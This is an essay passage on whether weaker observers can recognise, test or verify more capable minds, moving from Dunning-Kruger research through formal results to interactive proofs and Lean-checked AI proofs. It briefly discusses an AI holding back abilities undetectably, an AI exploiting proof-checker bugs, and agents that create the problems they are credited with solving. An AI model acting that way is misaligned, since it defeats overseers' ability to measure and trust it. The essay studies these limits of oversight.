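Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, similarly warns that organisations can go wrong by relying on the "wisdom of crowds" when too few people can identify the best idea. If three people in ten recognise the right answer and the other seven share a wrong one, the group will vote for the wrong one.

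Real graders don't strictly mark other people's answers against their own. If they did, a student who scored 9.2 out of 20 on Kruger and Dunning's grammar test would have given an average test about 7, more than 6 below its true score. The bottom students were off by only 3.5, probably because they gave their peers some benefit of the doubt. Someone who expects to get about 13 questions right already believes that about seven of her answers are wrong. If she doesn't know which, she can't tell where another student has done better, but she can allow for the possibility.

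Dunning's favourite example of unrecognised genius is Alfred Hitchcock's *Vertigo*. The film flopped on release, but more than 50 years later it came first in the British Film Institute's poll of the greatest films. Opinions about films can't be marked right or wrong as test answers can, so this example is weaker evidence than the test scores. Dunning also points out that nobody knows how often genius is never recognised, because somebody eventually noticed all the known cases.

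In Socrates' problem, a layman may believe a pretender as well as fail to recognise an expert. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026) describes research in which people judged whether scientific headlines were true. Most people were inclined to accept a headline whether it was true or false. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. If the same applies to judging people, accepting the pretender along with the doctor is a bigger problem for a layman than rejecting the doctor.

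### How much of this is a statistical artefact?

Critics argue that much of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most, comes from how the researchers analysed their data. A critique in Scientific American describes the same effect appearing among 1,154 fictional people who received random test scores and random estimates of their own rank. People in the bottom quarter have an average rank near the 12th percentile, but random self-estimates average about the 50th, so they seem to overestimate themselves by nearly 40 points. People in the top quarter seem to underestimate themselves by the same amount.

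The Dunning-Kruger effect looks smaller in actual scores than in percentile ranks. According to Fortune (2023), the bottom quarter on Kruger and Dunning's logic test scored 10 out of 20 and the top quarter scored 17, while both groups guessed about 14. The bottom group overestimated its score by about 4 points, and the top group underestimated its score by about 3.

Dunning told Corey Powell, in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Shows that People Don’t Know What They Don’t Know*, that critics tend to focus on the first two of the four original studies and ignore 25 years of later research. He said that the original paper had already discussed the problem, and that he and his colleagues had since investigated it in nine studies. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, used simulations to work out when the Dunning-Kruger pattern is an artefact. Random data can produce the pattern, so the pattern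 alone doesn't prove that unskilled people lack insight, though they may still lack it.

This dispute is about how people judge themselves. The random-data argument can't explain why Kruger and Dunning's top students graded others more accurately, because random grades would have given both groups an average correlation of zero. The small groups are a bigger concern, since the difference between them was barely statistically significant.

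Dunning's finding about perfect scores is more open to challenge, because nobody can overestimate a score of 20 out of 20, so every error lowers the average estimate. But if errors alone explained the finding, people should also have overestimated the student with four correct answers, whose score left far more room for error above than below. Dunning says they recognised this student correctly. Both results would make sense if people used their own answers to mark the students.

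Even a public record of wins and losses may not correct people's views of themselves. Patton and Dunning describe a recent study of chess players, whose Elo ratings predict how they will do against each other. On average, players thought their ratings understated their ability by up to 180 points. A player with a 180-point advantage scores about 74% against an opponent, so someone who feels underrated by that much expects to beat most people with the same rating.

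### Do smarter people judge intelligence better?

A recent German study tested how well people judge intelligence in general, rather than how well they mark answers. According to *The good judge of intelligence*, participants watched brief clips of 50 people reading out a weather report and explaining what symmetry is. They rated each person's intelligence on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with each person's intelligence test results, according to PsyPost's *intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*.

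Judges who were more intelligent or better at perceiving emotions were more accurate. However, no trait's correlation with accuracy exceeded 0.23, so no single trait accounted for more than about 5% of the variation in judges' accuracy. The most useful cues were how clearly the people in the videos spoke and how accurate or insightful their explanations were. A judge who knows what symmetry is can better assess an explanation of it.

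The study only weakly supports the view that it takes intelligence to recognise intelligence. A judge's overall accuracy also doesn't show whether they have more trouble with people above them than with people below them. Researchers would have to compare the judge's errors about the two groups to find out.

Knowing someone personally doesn't seem to help much. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites earlier research in which acquaintances' ratings correlated at 0.29 with measured intelligence. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, someone using those ratings to decide which of two people was more intelligent would be right about 59% of the time. People's ratings of their own intelligence were hardly better, at 0.32. Recognising a more intelligent person may therefore be hard largely because it is hard to judge anyone's intelligence without a test.

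### Could we fail to recognise a mind at all?

The people in these experiments at least knew that they were judging other people. A mind could conceivably be so far above ours that we wouldn't recognise it as a mind. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued against this possibility in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), although his subject was whether different cultures or sciences could have incomparable ways of thinking, not superintelligence.

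Davidson asks what could show that noises or marks are a language if we can't translate any of them. To treat them as speech, we have to think that whoever produces them has beliefs and means something by them. But we can't work out what speakers mean without some idea of what they believe, or vice versa. We can only start by assuming that they are right about most things by our own standards, and then match their sentences with the situations in which they use them. If that failed completely, we would have no reason to think they were speaking.

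Davidson rejects the reply that the sentences could still be true even if we can't translate them. He argues that we have no idea of what it is for a sentence to be true that doesn't involve translation. For instance, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the words "snow is white" translate the German.

Davidson also considers reaching an alien language through intermediaries. Suppose we can translate what Saturnians say, and they can translate what Plutonians say, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. Davidson argues that if a Saturnian told us he was translating Plutonian, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him correctly. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about a far superior mind from one that is only slightly superior, though Davidson seems to exaggerate it. If the Saturnian had been reliable about everything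 we could check, we would have some reason to believe him about the Plutonians.

Davidson's argument is weakest where it moves from what we could recognise to what could exist. Even if we could never recognise a language as one, its speakers might still understand each other. His argument also depends on translation failing completely. If a more intelligent being spoke to us in English about the weather, and to others of its kind about things we couldn't follow, we would have plenty of reason to think it had a mind.

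In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues that something can exist even if we are unable to recognise it. He imagines a world in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine and could never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If one of these people said that the idea of truths none of them could ever grasp made no sense, because nobody could say what those truths were, she would be wrong. Nagel thinks we could be in the same position relative to more capable minds.

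Nagel's example shows that some truths might be beyond us, but it doesn't describe a mind that we would fail to recognise. Nine-year-olds easily recognise that adults have minds. They can talk to adults about most everyday things, and they know that adults understand some things they don't. Davidson could accept all of this, since the children and the adults share most of their beliefs. Nagel also stipulates that his people can never learn more, but his opponents dispute whether adult humans have a similar fixed limit.

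In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his argument is that a brain could run any program, given enough time and memory, a view he shares with Demis Hassabis. A superior mind could then differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can extend both with tools. On this view, believing that some things are explicable but forever beyond human understanding is like believing in the supernatural.

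A person can run a program without understanding it. Someone could follow Turing's pencil-and-paper rules for playing chess without knowing why any of the moves were good. They could in principle run a superintelligence's program the same way and understand none of its answers. Deutsch would say that people can also create new explanations, but the theory of computation doesn't prove that they can create every possible one.

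Time matters too, as it did in the argument between LeCun and Hassabis, because an observer may be too slow to follow a faster mind. A person performing one step per second would need about 32 million years to follow one second of work by a machine that performs a million billion steps per second. Tools could shorten this, but if a tool does nearly all of the thinking, it is doubtful that the person using it has understood the result.

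### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer asks whether people could sensibly instruct an AI as far above us as we are above ants, a much larger gap than the one between children and adults. Such an AI would have options that no human could imagine, so no human author can give an example of one. Conitzer instead writes seven imaginary memoirs by humans whose purpose is to do what ants want.

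In one memoir the humans do only jobs that the ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never develop a theory of disease, and don't know what to do when the ants start dying in large numbers. In another they study disease in their spare time and identify the fungus responsible, but carry on with the same jobs. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where to find food, but can't explain infection to them. If humans may act only in ways that the ants recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but can't develop a fungicide.

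The humans with more freedom do things that the ants could never have anticipated. Some colonise other planets to protect the ants from meteorites and volcanoes, while the ants live in unchanged ant hills and don't know what a planet is. Others set up a council to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and it decides to put some ants on spaceships that travel at close to the speed of light.

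An observer who doesn't understand someone's methods can judge them by counting their results, but this can fail if that person also controls the problems they solve. One memoir describes humans who enjoy killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms, release them next to ant colonies and spear them, sometimes too late to save some of the ants. Ants who could count dead anteaters would conclude that these humans were excellent guardians. A layman who counted recovered patients would make the same mistake if the healer had secretly poisoned them first.

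Conitzer admits that the analogy is imperfect. Ants didn't create humans and could never have given them instructions, and both evolved, whereas people design AI. He argues that these differences don't matter because he is asking what success would look like, not how it might come about.

A more serious difference is that people, like Nagel's philosophical nine-year-old, can wonder whether anyone is smarter than they are, whereas ants can't. People can also ask questions, keep records and invent tests, so the ants' failure to recognise what humans are doing is poor evidence that humans would fail in the same way. Conitzer's comparison also assumes that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above ants, so it can't show that such a gap is possible.

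He considers Deutsch's view that people could learn to understand anything important, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of human comprehension, since physicists have made little progress towards an intuitive understanding of it in a century. But physicists accept quantum theory because it predicts the results of experiments with great accuracy. If a superior mind gave us a theory that nobody found intuitive, we could test its predictions in the same way.

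## What can a less capable observer never establish?

Kruger and Dunning's weakest students could have graded their peers perfectly with an answer key. Several researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that a less capable observer can never establish certain things about a more capable mind. Their proofs rely on assumptions about the observer, the mind or both, and how much each result matters in practice depends on those assumptions.

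### Four glasses of wine

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the principle that nobody can judge a difference they can't perceive. An agent's partition groups together the inputs that the agent can't tell apart. Mahran assumes that an agent always gives the same reply to inputs in the same group, which excludes agents that remember earlier questions or answer at random.

Suppose the inputs are four glasses of wine: (1) a dry red, (2) a sweet red, (3) a dry white and (4) a sweet white. The evaluator has lost her sense of taste and can tell the wines apart only by colour, so her partition is {1,2} and {3,4}. On Mahran's definition, she can grade a test only if the acceptable replies are the same for any two glasses that look the same to her. "Is it red or white?" meets this condition, but "Is it sweet or dry?" doesn't.

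| Examinee | Partition | Result when asked the colour of all four |
|---|---|---|
| Sees colour but can't taste | {1,2}, {3,4} | Can pass |
| Sees colour and tastes sweetness | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | Can pass |
| Can neither see nor taste | {1,2,3,4} | Must fail |
| Tastes sweetness but wears a blindfold | {1,3}, {2,4} | Must fail |

The examinee who can tell all four glasses apart can pass every test the evaluator can grade, as long as every question has a reply she would accept. He works out which of her two groups a glass belongs to, ignores its sweetness, and gives a reply she accepts for that group.

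An examinee who cannot tell the four wines apart has to give the same answer for all of them. If he says "red", he is wrong about the whites. To be sure of catching him, the evaluator has to ask about both a red and a white, and must not accept the same answer for both. If the test accepted "wine" for every glass, he would pass.

Mahran proves that the same holds for any set of inputs. Someone who draws every distinction the evaluator draws can pass every test she can grade, while someone who misses even one must fail at least one such test if she tries every input. The most demanding test is the "echo test", in which she hands over a glass and accepts any glass in return that looks the same to her. Anyone who can tell enough glasses apart to pass it can tell enough apart to pass her other tests.

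### A floor without a ceiling

There are 15 ways to divide four glasses into groups. An examinee who names the colour of each glass correctly must be able to tell each red from each white, which rules out 11 of the 15. The remaining four are the evaluator's own partition and three finer ones. She can't tell which of these he has, because he could give the same replies with any of them. Passing therefore sets only a lower bound on how much he can tell apart.

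AI testers already treat scores as lower bounds, usually because they may not have found the best way to get a system to perform. Mahran's reason is instead that the evaluator's own perception limits what she can learn from the replies. Pressing the examinee harder doesn't remove this limit.

Failing a test doesn't set an upper limit on ability either. The blindfolded taster gets the colours wrong but perceives a difference that the evaluator can't. Of the 11 partitions that lead to failure, only the one that puts all the glasses in one group is strictly coarser than the evaluator's. Each of the other ten separates at least one pair of glasses that look the same to her. A system may also hold back an ability, and the evaluator may not be able to tell from its replies alone whether it is doing so or lacks the ability.

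A sharper examinee who cooperates can still show the evaluator that he is sharper. She could secretly pencil a mark on the underside of each of the two red glasses to tell them apart, shuffle them, and ask him which is sweeter. If she repeated this ten times, a guesser would have a 1 in 512 chance of choosing the same glass every time. An examinee who did so would almost certainly be perceiving something she can't taste. The marks are an aid that, in Mahran's terms, makes her a sharper evaluator, since she can now tell the two reds apart. The theorem therefore limits what she can establish with a given set of aids.

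The floor, though, is harder to establish than the theorem suggests, because nobody can try every input to a modern AI system. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and the examinee confuses only one pair that the evaluator can tell apart, giving both the same reply when it is right for just one of them. If she tries 1,000 inputs at random, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the one he gets wrong. An examinee can also guess correctly. Mahran calculates that someone who can't tell a red from a white has at most a one in four chance of getting both right. If the evaluator asks about each of them five times, his chance of getting every answer right falls to about one in a thousand.

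### Telling things apart is not competence

A photocopier could pass an echo test that used printed pages, although it understands nothing on them. Mahran accepts this and describes discrimination as necessary but not sufficient for competence. For example, someone who can't tell reds from whites can't name their colours reliably, but being able to tell them apart doesn't guarantee knowing the words.

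The theory leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. A chess beginner and a grandmaster can both tell any two positions apart, so their partitions of chess positions are identical. The theory therefore treats them as equals, though the beginner would lose every game. She also can't grade answers to "What is the best move here?", because she doesn't know the best moves. The theory still counts it as a question she can grade, since she can tell apart any two positions with different best moves. Mahran acknowledges that the model doesn't represent whether an agent can work out a reply.

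The layman in Socrates' problem is in the same position as the beginner. He can hear that the doctor and the pretender recommend different treatments, but can't work out which is right. This differs from the problem Mahran's theorem explains, where some observers miss the differences.

### Who evaluates the evaluator?

An evaluator can't discover from her own perceptions which distinctions she is missing, just as a colour-blind person can't see that certain shades differ. To find out whether she is sharp enough to judge, she would need a sharper evaluator, and the same question would then arise about that evaluator. Pesce's chain of ever greater superintelligences is a version of this regress.

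Mahran points out that the chain need not be infinite. With four glasses, it has at most four members, from someone who perceives no differences to someone who separates every glass. But nobody lower down can certify that someone has reached the top. When the sharper taster tells the evaluator that glass 2 is sweet and glass 1 is dry, she can learn that he tastes a difference, but not whether he has the two glasses the right way round. Mahran concludes that people can't verify that their supervisor is adequate if "adequate" means answering correctly where the people themselves perceive no difference.

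This conclusion holds only if the evaluator's sole evidence is the taster's replies. She can't taste sugar, but she could boil a spoonful of each wine dry and see which leaves more syrup, much as Socrates' layman could count recoveries. Mahran could reply that she perceives the syrup, so the experiment has only made her a sharper evaluator. That is true, but it means she can become sharper without finding anyone sharper than herself. The regress stops wherever an experiment turns a difference she can't perceive into one she can. It remains a problem for questions that no available experiment would settle.

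Evaluators can also combine their perceptions. Someone who sees only colour and someone who tastes only sweetness can together tell all four glasses apart, although neither is more perceptive than the other.

### Chaitin's theorem

Other results concern what can be proved in a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can check.

The complexity of a string of zeros and ones is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The Legg-Hutter score measures complexity in the same way. A million zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. Showing that a string has high complexity is harder, because one has to rule out every short program. Gregory Chaitin proved that for each consistent formal system there is a bound such that the system can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it, even though all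 but finitely many strings do exceed it.

A program could search every possible proof until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity of more than 2,000 bits, then print that string and stop. Suppose the axioms and search instructions take 1,000 bits, and writing the number 2,000 takes another 11. If the program found such a proof, 1,011 bits would be enough to print a string proven to need more than 2,000. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof.

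In general, if the axioms and the search take *c* bits, the program needs about *c* + log₂ *n* bits to look for a string of complexity greater than *n*. The contradiction arises whenever

$$c + \log_2 n < n$$

which is true for every sufficiently large *n*.

This rules out a proof, but we can still be practically certain that a string is complex. If you toss a fair coin 3,000 times and record the results as zeros and ones, there are 2^3000 possible strings, but fewer than 2^2001 programs of at most 2,000 bits. The chance that one of those programs prints your string is below 2^(−999), or less than one in 10^300. Its complexity is therefore almost certainly above 2,000 bits, although the formal system in the example could never prove it.

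### Powerful predictors

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, adapted Chaitin's argument to programs that predict. A predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each next digit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited time and data.

No predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate. Given any predictor, we can write a program that runs it at each step and outputs the opposite of its guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. Since this program is only slightly longer than the predictor, every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn all sequences with a complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly *n* bits or more.

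Such predictors exist for every *n*, but once *n* is large enough, a given formal system can't prove that any particular predictor is one of them. If it could, a short program could search for the proof and print the predictor, which would then have low complexity after all. Legg estimates that this limit is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, and infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

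A genius and a novice who use the same axioms face the same limit, so the theorem doesn't put a less capable observer at any particular disadvantage. It also concerns a very demanding kind of ability. Legg shows that a single simple predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit some program can produce in fewer than 2^*n* steps, at least for large *n*. The sequences that require a complex predictor take so long to compute that nobody could generate much of one in practice. A farmer who wants to know which of two forecasters is better can compare their records without proving that either could learn such sequences.

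A measure of difficulty can also avoid Chaitin's limit by including running time. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a test built from inverse problems, such as finding the pattern behind a sequence, which are hard to solve but easy to verify. The problems are graded by Levin's Kt, a measure of complexity that counts both a program's length and its running time. In principle, we can calculate Kt by running every sufficiently short program for a limited time, so Chaitin's argument doesn't apply. The paper reports a general method that lets a weaker examiner set certified problems and anticipate their difficulty before any leading system can solve them. Small language models can check answers to even very hard problems.

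### Knowing another machine's code

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) examines what one machine can know about another. Each of these highly idealised machines sits in an empty room for eternity, listing everything it knows. It knows everything that follows logically from its other knowledge, and everything it knows is true. A computer program could produce its complete list.

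Alexander ranks these machines by how far they can count beyond infinity. Ordinals extend the ordinary counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers comes the first infinite ordinal, ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Some programs stand for ordinals:

| What the program prints | Ordinal it stands for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The program for 0 | 1 |
| The program for 1 | 2 |
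| The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| The program for ω | ω + 1 |

A program can stand for an ordinal, which is the first one greater than all those its outputs stand for. Many programs don't stand for any ordinal, and Alexander suggests that finding programs for larger ordinals takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalise. A machine's intelligence is the first ordinal greater than all those for which it knows a program.

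Alexander proved that machine A ranks above machine B if A knows B's code and knows that B is truthful. A uses the code to write a new program that prints every program B knows to stand for an ordinal. Since A knows that B is truthful, it knows that all of these programs do stand for ordinals. It therefore knows that the new program stands for the first ordinal above them all, which is B's score. Because A knows a program for B's score, its own score is higher.

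It follows that if machine B ranks at least as high as machine A, then A can't know both B's code and that everything B knows is true. A machine can't know both of these things about itself either, a result that Alexander credits to Reinhardt. But the theorem doesn't rule out A knowing just one of the two facts about B, or knowing that B ranks above it.

Alexander uses the theorem to question whether machines could go on designing ever more intelligent machines, as Good expected. A designer presumably knows the code of the machine it designs and wants that machine to believe only true things. If the designer knows it has succeeded, the new machine must rank below it. The argument is weak in requiring this knowledge, because engineers can have good evidence that a machine is reliable without knowing that all its mathematical beliefs are true. Alexander allows for an exception in which two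 designers each write part of the code and keep that part secret from the other.

The theorem's assumption about time is even less realistic, because Alexander's machines have unlimited time to work out the consequences of a piece of code. People have limited time, which is why someone who has read a chess engine's code still loses to it.

### Is superintelligence undecidable?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. The paper appeals to Rice's theorem, which concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

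If a superintelligent program S exists, no procedure can always tell whether a program is superintelligent. Suppose one could. For any program T, we could write a third program that runs T first and then behaves exactly like S. If T finishes, the third program is superintelligent in what it outputs. If T runs forever, the third program never answers anything, so it is not superintelligent. We could therefore use the procedure to find out whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed no procedure can do.

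Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence depends on speed as well as output. In Fox's example, a version of ChatGPT takes a year to answer each question. The delay would probably affect how intelligent we thought it was, however good its answers were. The argument is even stronger for superintelligence, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must also beat them at very fast chess.

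Fox therefore conjectures that superintelligence requires a machine to answer within some time limit. In that case Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because two programs can give identical answers while only one is fast enough to be superintelligent. In the example above, if T took a billion years to finish, the third program would be far too slow. Fox shows only that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out deciding whether any given program is superintelligent. Whether we can remains open until someone defines superintelligence more precisely.

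*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI for every agent. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. However, Rice's theorem covers programs without resource limits, and Majumdar's agents have limited resources by definition. Majumdar doesn't explain why the theorem should still hold for such agents, so the proof is open to much the same objection as Alfonseca and colleagues' argument.

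Fox points out that Rice's theorem, even where it applies, rules out a single procedure that works for all programs but still allows a correct verdict on a particular one. No procedure can determine for every program whether it finishes, but anyone can see that a program finishes if its only instruction is to stop. We also don't have to judge arbitrary programs, because people decide what goes into the machines they build. Fox worries that this advantage is disappearing, since developers understand so little of how their most advanced systems work.

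A definition can also avoid undecidability by using a fixed list of tasks. The invented benchmark described earlier has 2,000 problems. If the definition allows an hour for each, we can run any system on all of them in about 12 weeks, stopping it whenever it exceeds the limit, and count its correct answers. This procedure always produces a result. We still need an answer key, but that problem has nothing to do with Rice's theorem.

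Majumdar also argues that no finite set of observations can decide whether a system has AGI for every possible mix of tasks. Borderline cases support this. If the definition allows a system to fail on 1% of tasks, a test of ordinary length can't distinguish a system that fails on 1% from one that fails on 1.01%. Clear cases are much easier to decide. In a random sample of 1,000 tasks, a system that just meets the standard will fail about 10, and one that fails on 5% of tasks will fail about 50. The sample has to come from the mix of tasks named in the definition, since a system that fails on 1% of one mix might fail on half of another.

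## When can you check a result you could not have found?

Scoring the invented benchmark's 2,000 problems requires an answer key, but a marker can check answers to some problems without one. Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051. If you divide by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, you will fail 22 times before you reach 83, which goes in exactly 97 times. If somebody tells you 83 and 97, you can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

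If someone tells you that 8051 is 83 × 97, you can check it by multiplying, without knowing how they found the factors. They may have tried every prime, or noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The gap in effort between finding and checking widens as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications, or about a day at one per second. Recovering the primes from their product by dividing by one prime after another would take more than 10^296 divisions. Much better methods exist, but nobody has publicly factored a well-chosen product of that size.

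NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, evidence that one can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Suppose a host wants to know whether 30 guests can sit at three tables with no two enemies at the same table. There are 3^30 arrangements, about 206 trillion, but anyone with a seating plan can check it against the list of enemies.

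Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP cannot be solved quickly, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is still unproved. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026. He says researchers had considered it a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

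A seating plan that works proves that one exists. If no plan works, a very clever friend of the host may know this and still have no short proof to show the host. A conversation with the friend can sometimes persuade the host when no short proof would.

### The two-ball test

Cora is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to her. Raj tells her that one is red and the other green, and she wants to know whether he really sees a difference. She shows him a ball in each hand, hides them behind her back, and either swaps them or doesn't, choosing at random. Then she shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them.

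If Raj sees the difference, he will be right every time. If he doesn't, he can only guess, and his chance of being right in all 20 rounds is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million. Cora can mark his answers because she knows what she did with her own hands, just as the evaluator with the wine glasses could rely on her pencil marks.

Raj might see the difference only in poor light and be right 75% of the time. He would then have about a 0.3% chance of getting all 20 right, so Cora should count his correct answers instead of demanding a perfect score. Over 100 rounds he would get about 75 right, and a guesser has less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing that well.

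As with the wine, Cora learns only that Raj perceives some difference, which might be a scratch on one ball. But an observer can confirm a distinction they can't draw themselves if the other party chooses to show it.

### Questioning a more powerful mind

The two-ball test is a simple interactive proof. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time puts questions, some of them chosen at random, to a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince her of a true claim, but no prover, however powerful or dishonest, has more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one. Unlike the farmer with his forecaster, she therefore doesn't have to assume that the prover is honest.

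One such method checks a sum that is too long to add up. We can see how it works with a short sum. Take the formula

$$g(x,y) = 2x + 3xy + y$$

If x and y can each be 0 or 1, *g* has four values, 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. Suppose a prover claims the total is 10, and the verifier has time to work out only one value of *g* herself.

She asks him for a formula in x that gives the total over both values of y. The true formula is 7x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 8 when x is 1, for a total of 9. He needs a total of 10, so he sends 8x + 1 instead. She picks a random number for x, say 5. His formula gives 41, so he now has to show that g(5,0) and g(5,1) add up to 41. She asks him for a formula for g(5,y) and picks a random number for y, say 7. Then she works out g(5,7) herself and finds that it doesn't match his formula.

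| | True | What the liar claims |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the four values | 9 | 10 |
| Formula with x left open | 7x + 1 | 8x + 1 |
| Value at x = 5 | 36 | 41 |
| Formula with y left open | 16y + 10 | 21y + 10 |
| Value at y = 7 | 122 | 157 |

Each lie forces him to tell another unless she happens to pick a number at which his formula agrees with the true one. The formulas are two different straight lines, so they agree at one number at most. If he had known that she would choose x = 0, where both give 1, he could have told the truth from then on and escaped detection. If she picks at random from a million numbers, his chance of escaping is at most one in a million per round. With 60 variables of the same kind, the sum has more than a billion billion terms, but she needs only 60 rounds and evaluates the formula being summed once.

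In 1990 Adi Shamir used this approach to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers a prover can demonstrate to a quick verifier in this way. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with limited memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes every question in NP and the opposite of each one, so the host's friend can prove that no seating plan works by proving that the number of workable plans is zero. It also includes whether White can force a win within n² moves on an n-by-n chessboard. A written list of White's replies to everything Black might do could be too long to check, but a powerful enough player could convince the verifier in a conversation of manageable length.

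At least for questions in PSPACE, Shamir's theorem contradicts both Pesce's argument that only a greater superintelligence could check a superintelligence and Yegge's slogan "Superhuman means unverifiable". But a verifier can't confirm answers outside PSPACE this way. Even a mind that knew which programs run forever couldn't, in general, prove it to the verifier. The prover may also need far more power than it takes to find the answer. A player who is much better at chess than the verifier still couldn't calculate the formulas the verifier asks for. The question also has to be mathematically exact, although researchers have adapted the idea to questions in ordinary language, in experiments where AI systems debate in front of a judge.

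### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians can also write out a proof in enough detail for a machine to check. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition that David Hilbert proposed about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of statements. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A then B". A program can check every line by comparing symbols, which requires no understanding of what they mean or why anyone would want to prove the result.

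Lean is the most popular program of this kind among mathematicians, as Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, has to check every proof before Lean accepts it. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems. Formal proofs used to require enormous human effort. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days.

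On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean long. Someone reading one line per second nonstop would need more than six months to finish it. One checker, nanoda, checked it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026).

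The next day, developers and users in the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody yet understood the proof. The communities relied on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the proof appeared.

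| Question | What could go wrong | What the communities did |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what it should? | The code proves some other claim | Used a statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | It contains errors | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Someone has altered a definition or added an axiom | Used two tools to compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
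| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the checker lets a false proof through | Ran several checkers written in different programming languages |

The danger in the last row is real, as Lean's developers had to fix flaws in the kernel in August 2026. They have since added more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof under close human supervision. Claude also helped find the Riemann proof, so it matters that checkers written by other programmers accepted the Riemann proof too.

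Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes that he had not seen a system try this without being asked to. A false proof would now have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share a bug.

### Checked, understood, or both

The evidence for another November 2026 result was more varied. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns yes-or-no questions about random data. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that, for most such data, quantum computers can't answer these questions by reading exponentially less of it than ordinary computers do.

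Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, hadn't yet understood the proof when PSI announced it. But in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he gave two reasons for believing it: Lean had checked it, and other experts had worked through and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an explanation for their colleagues. Their understanding adds little certainty about the logic, but it is an independent check that the theorem is the one people wanted. It also lets them use the proof's ideas elsewhere.

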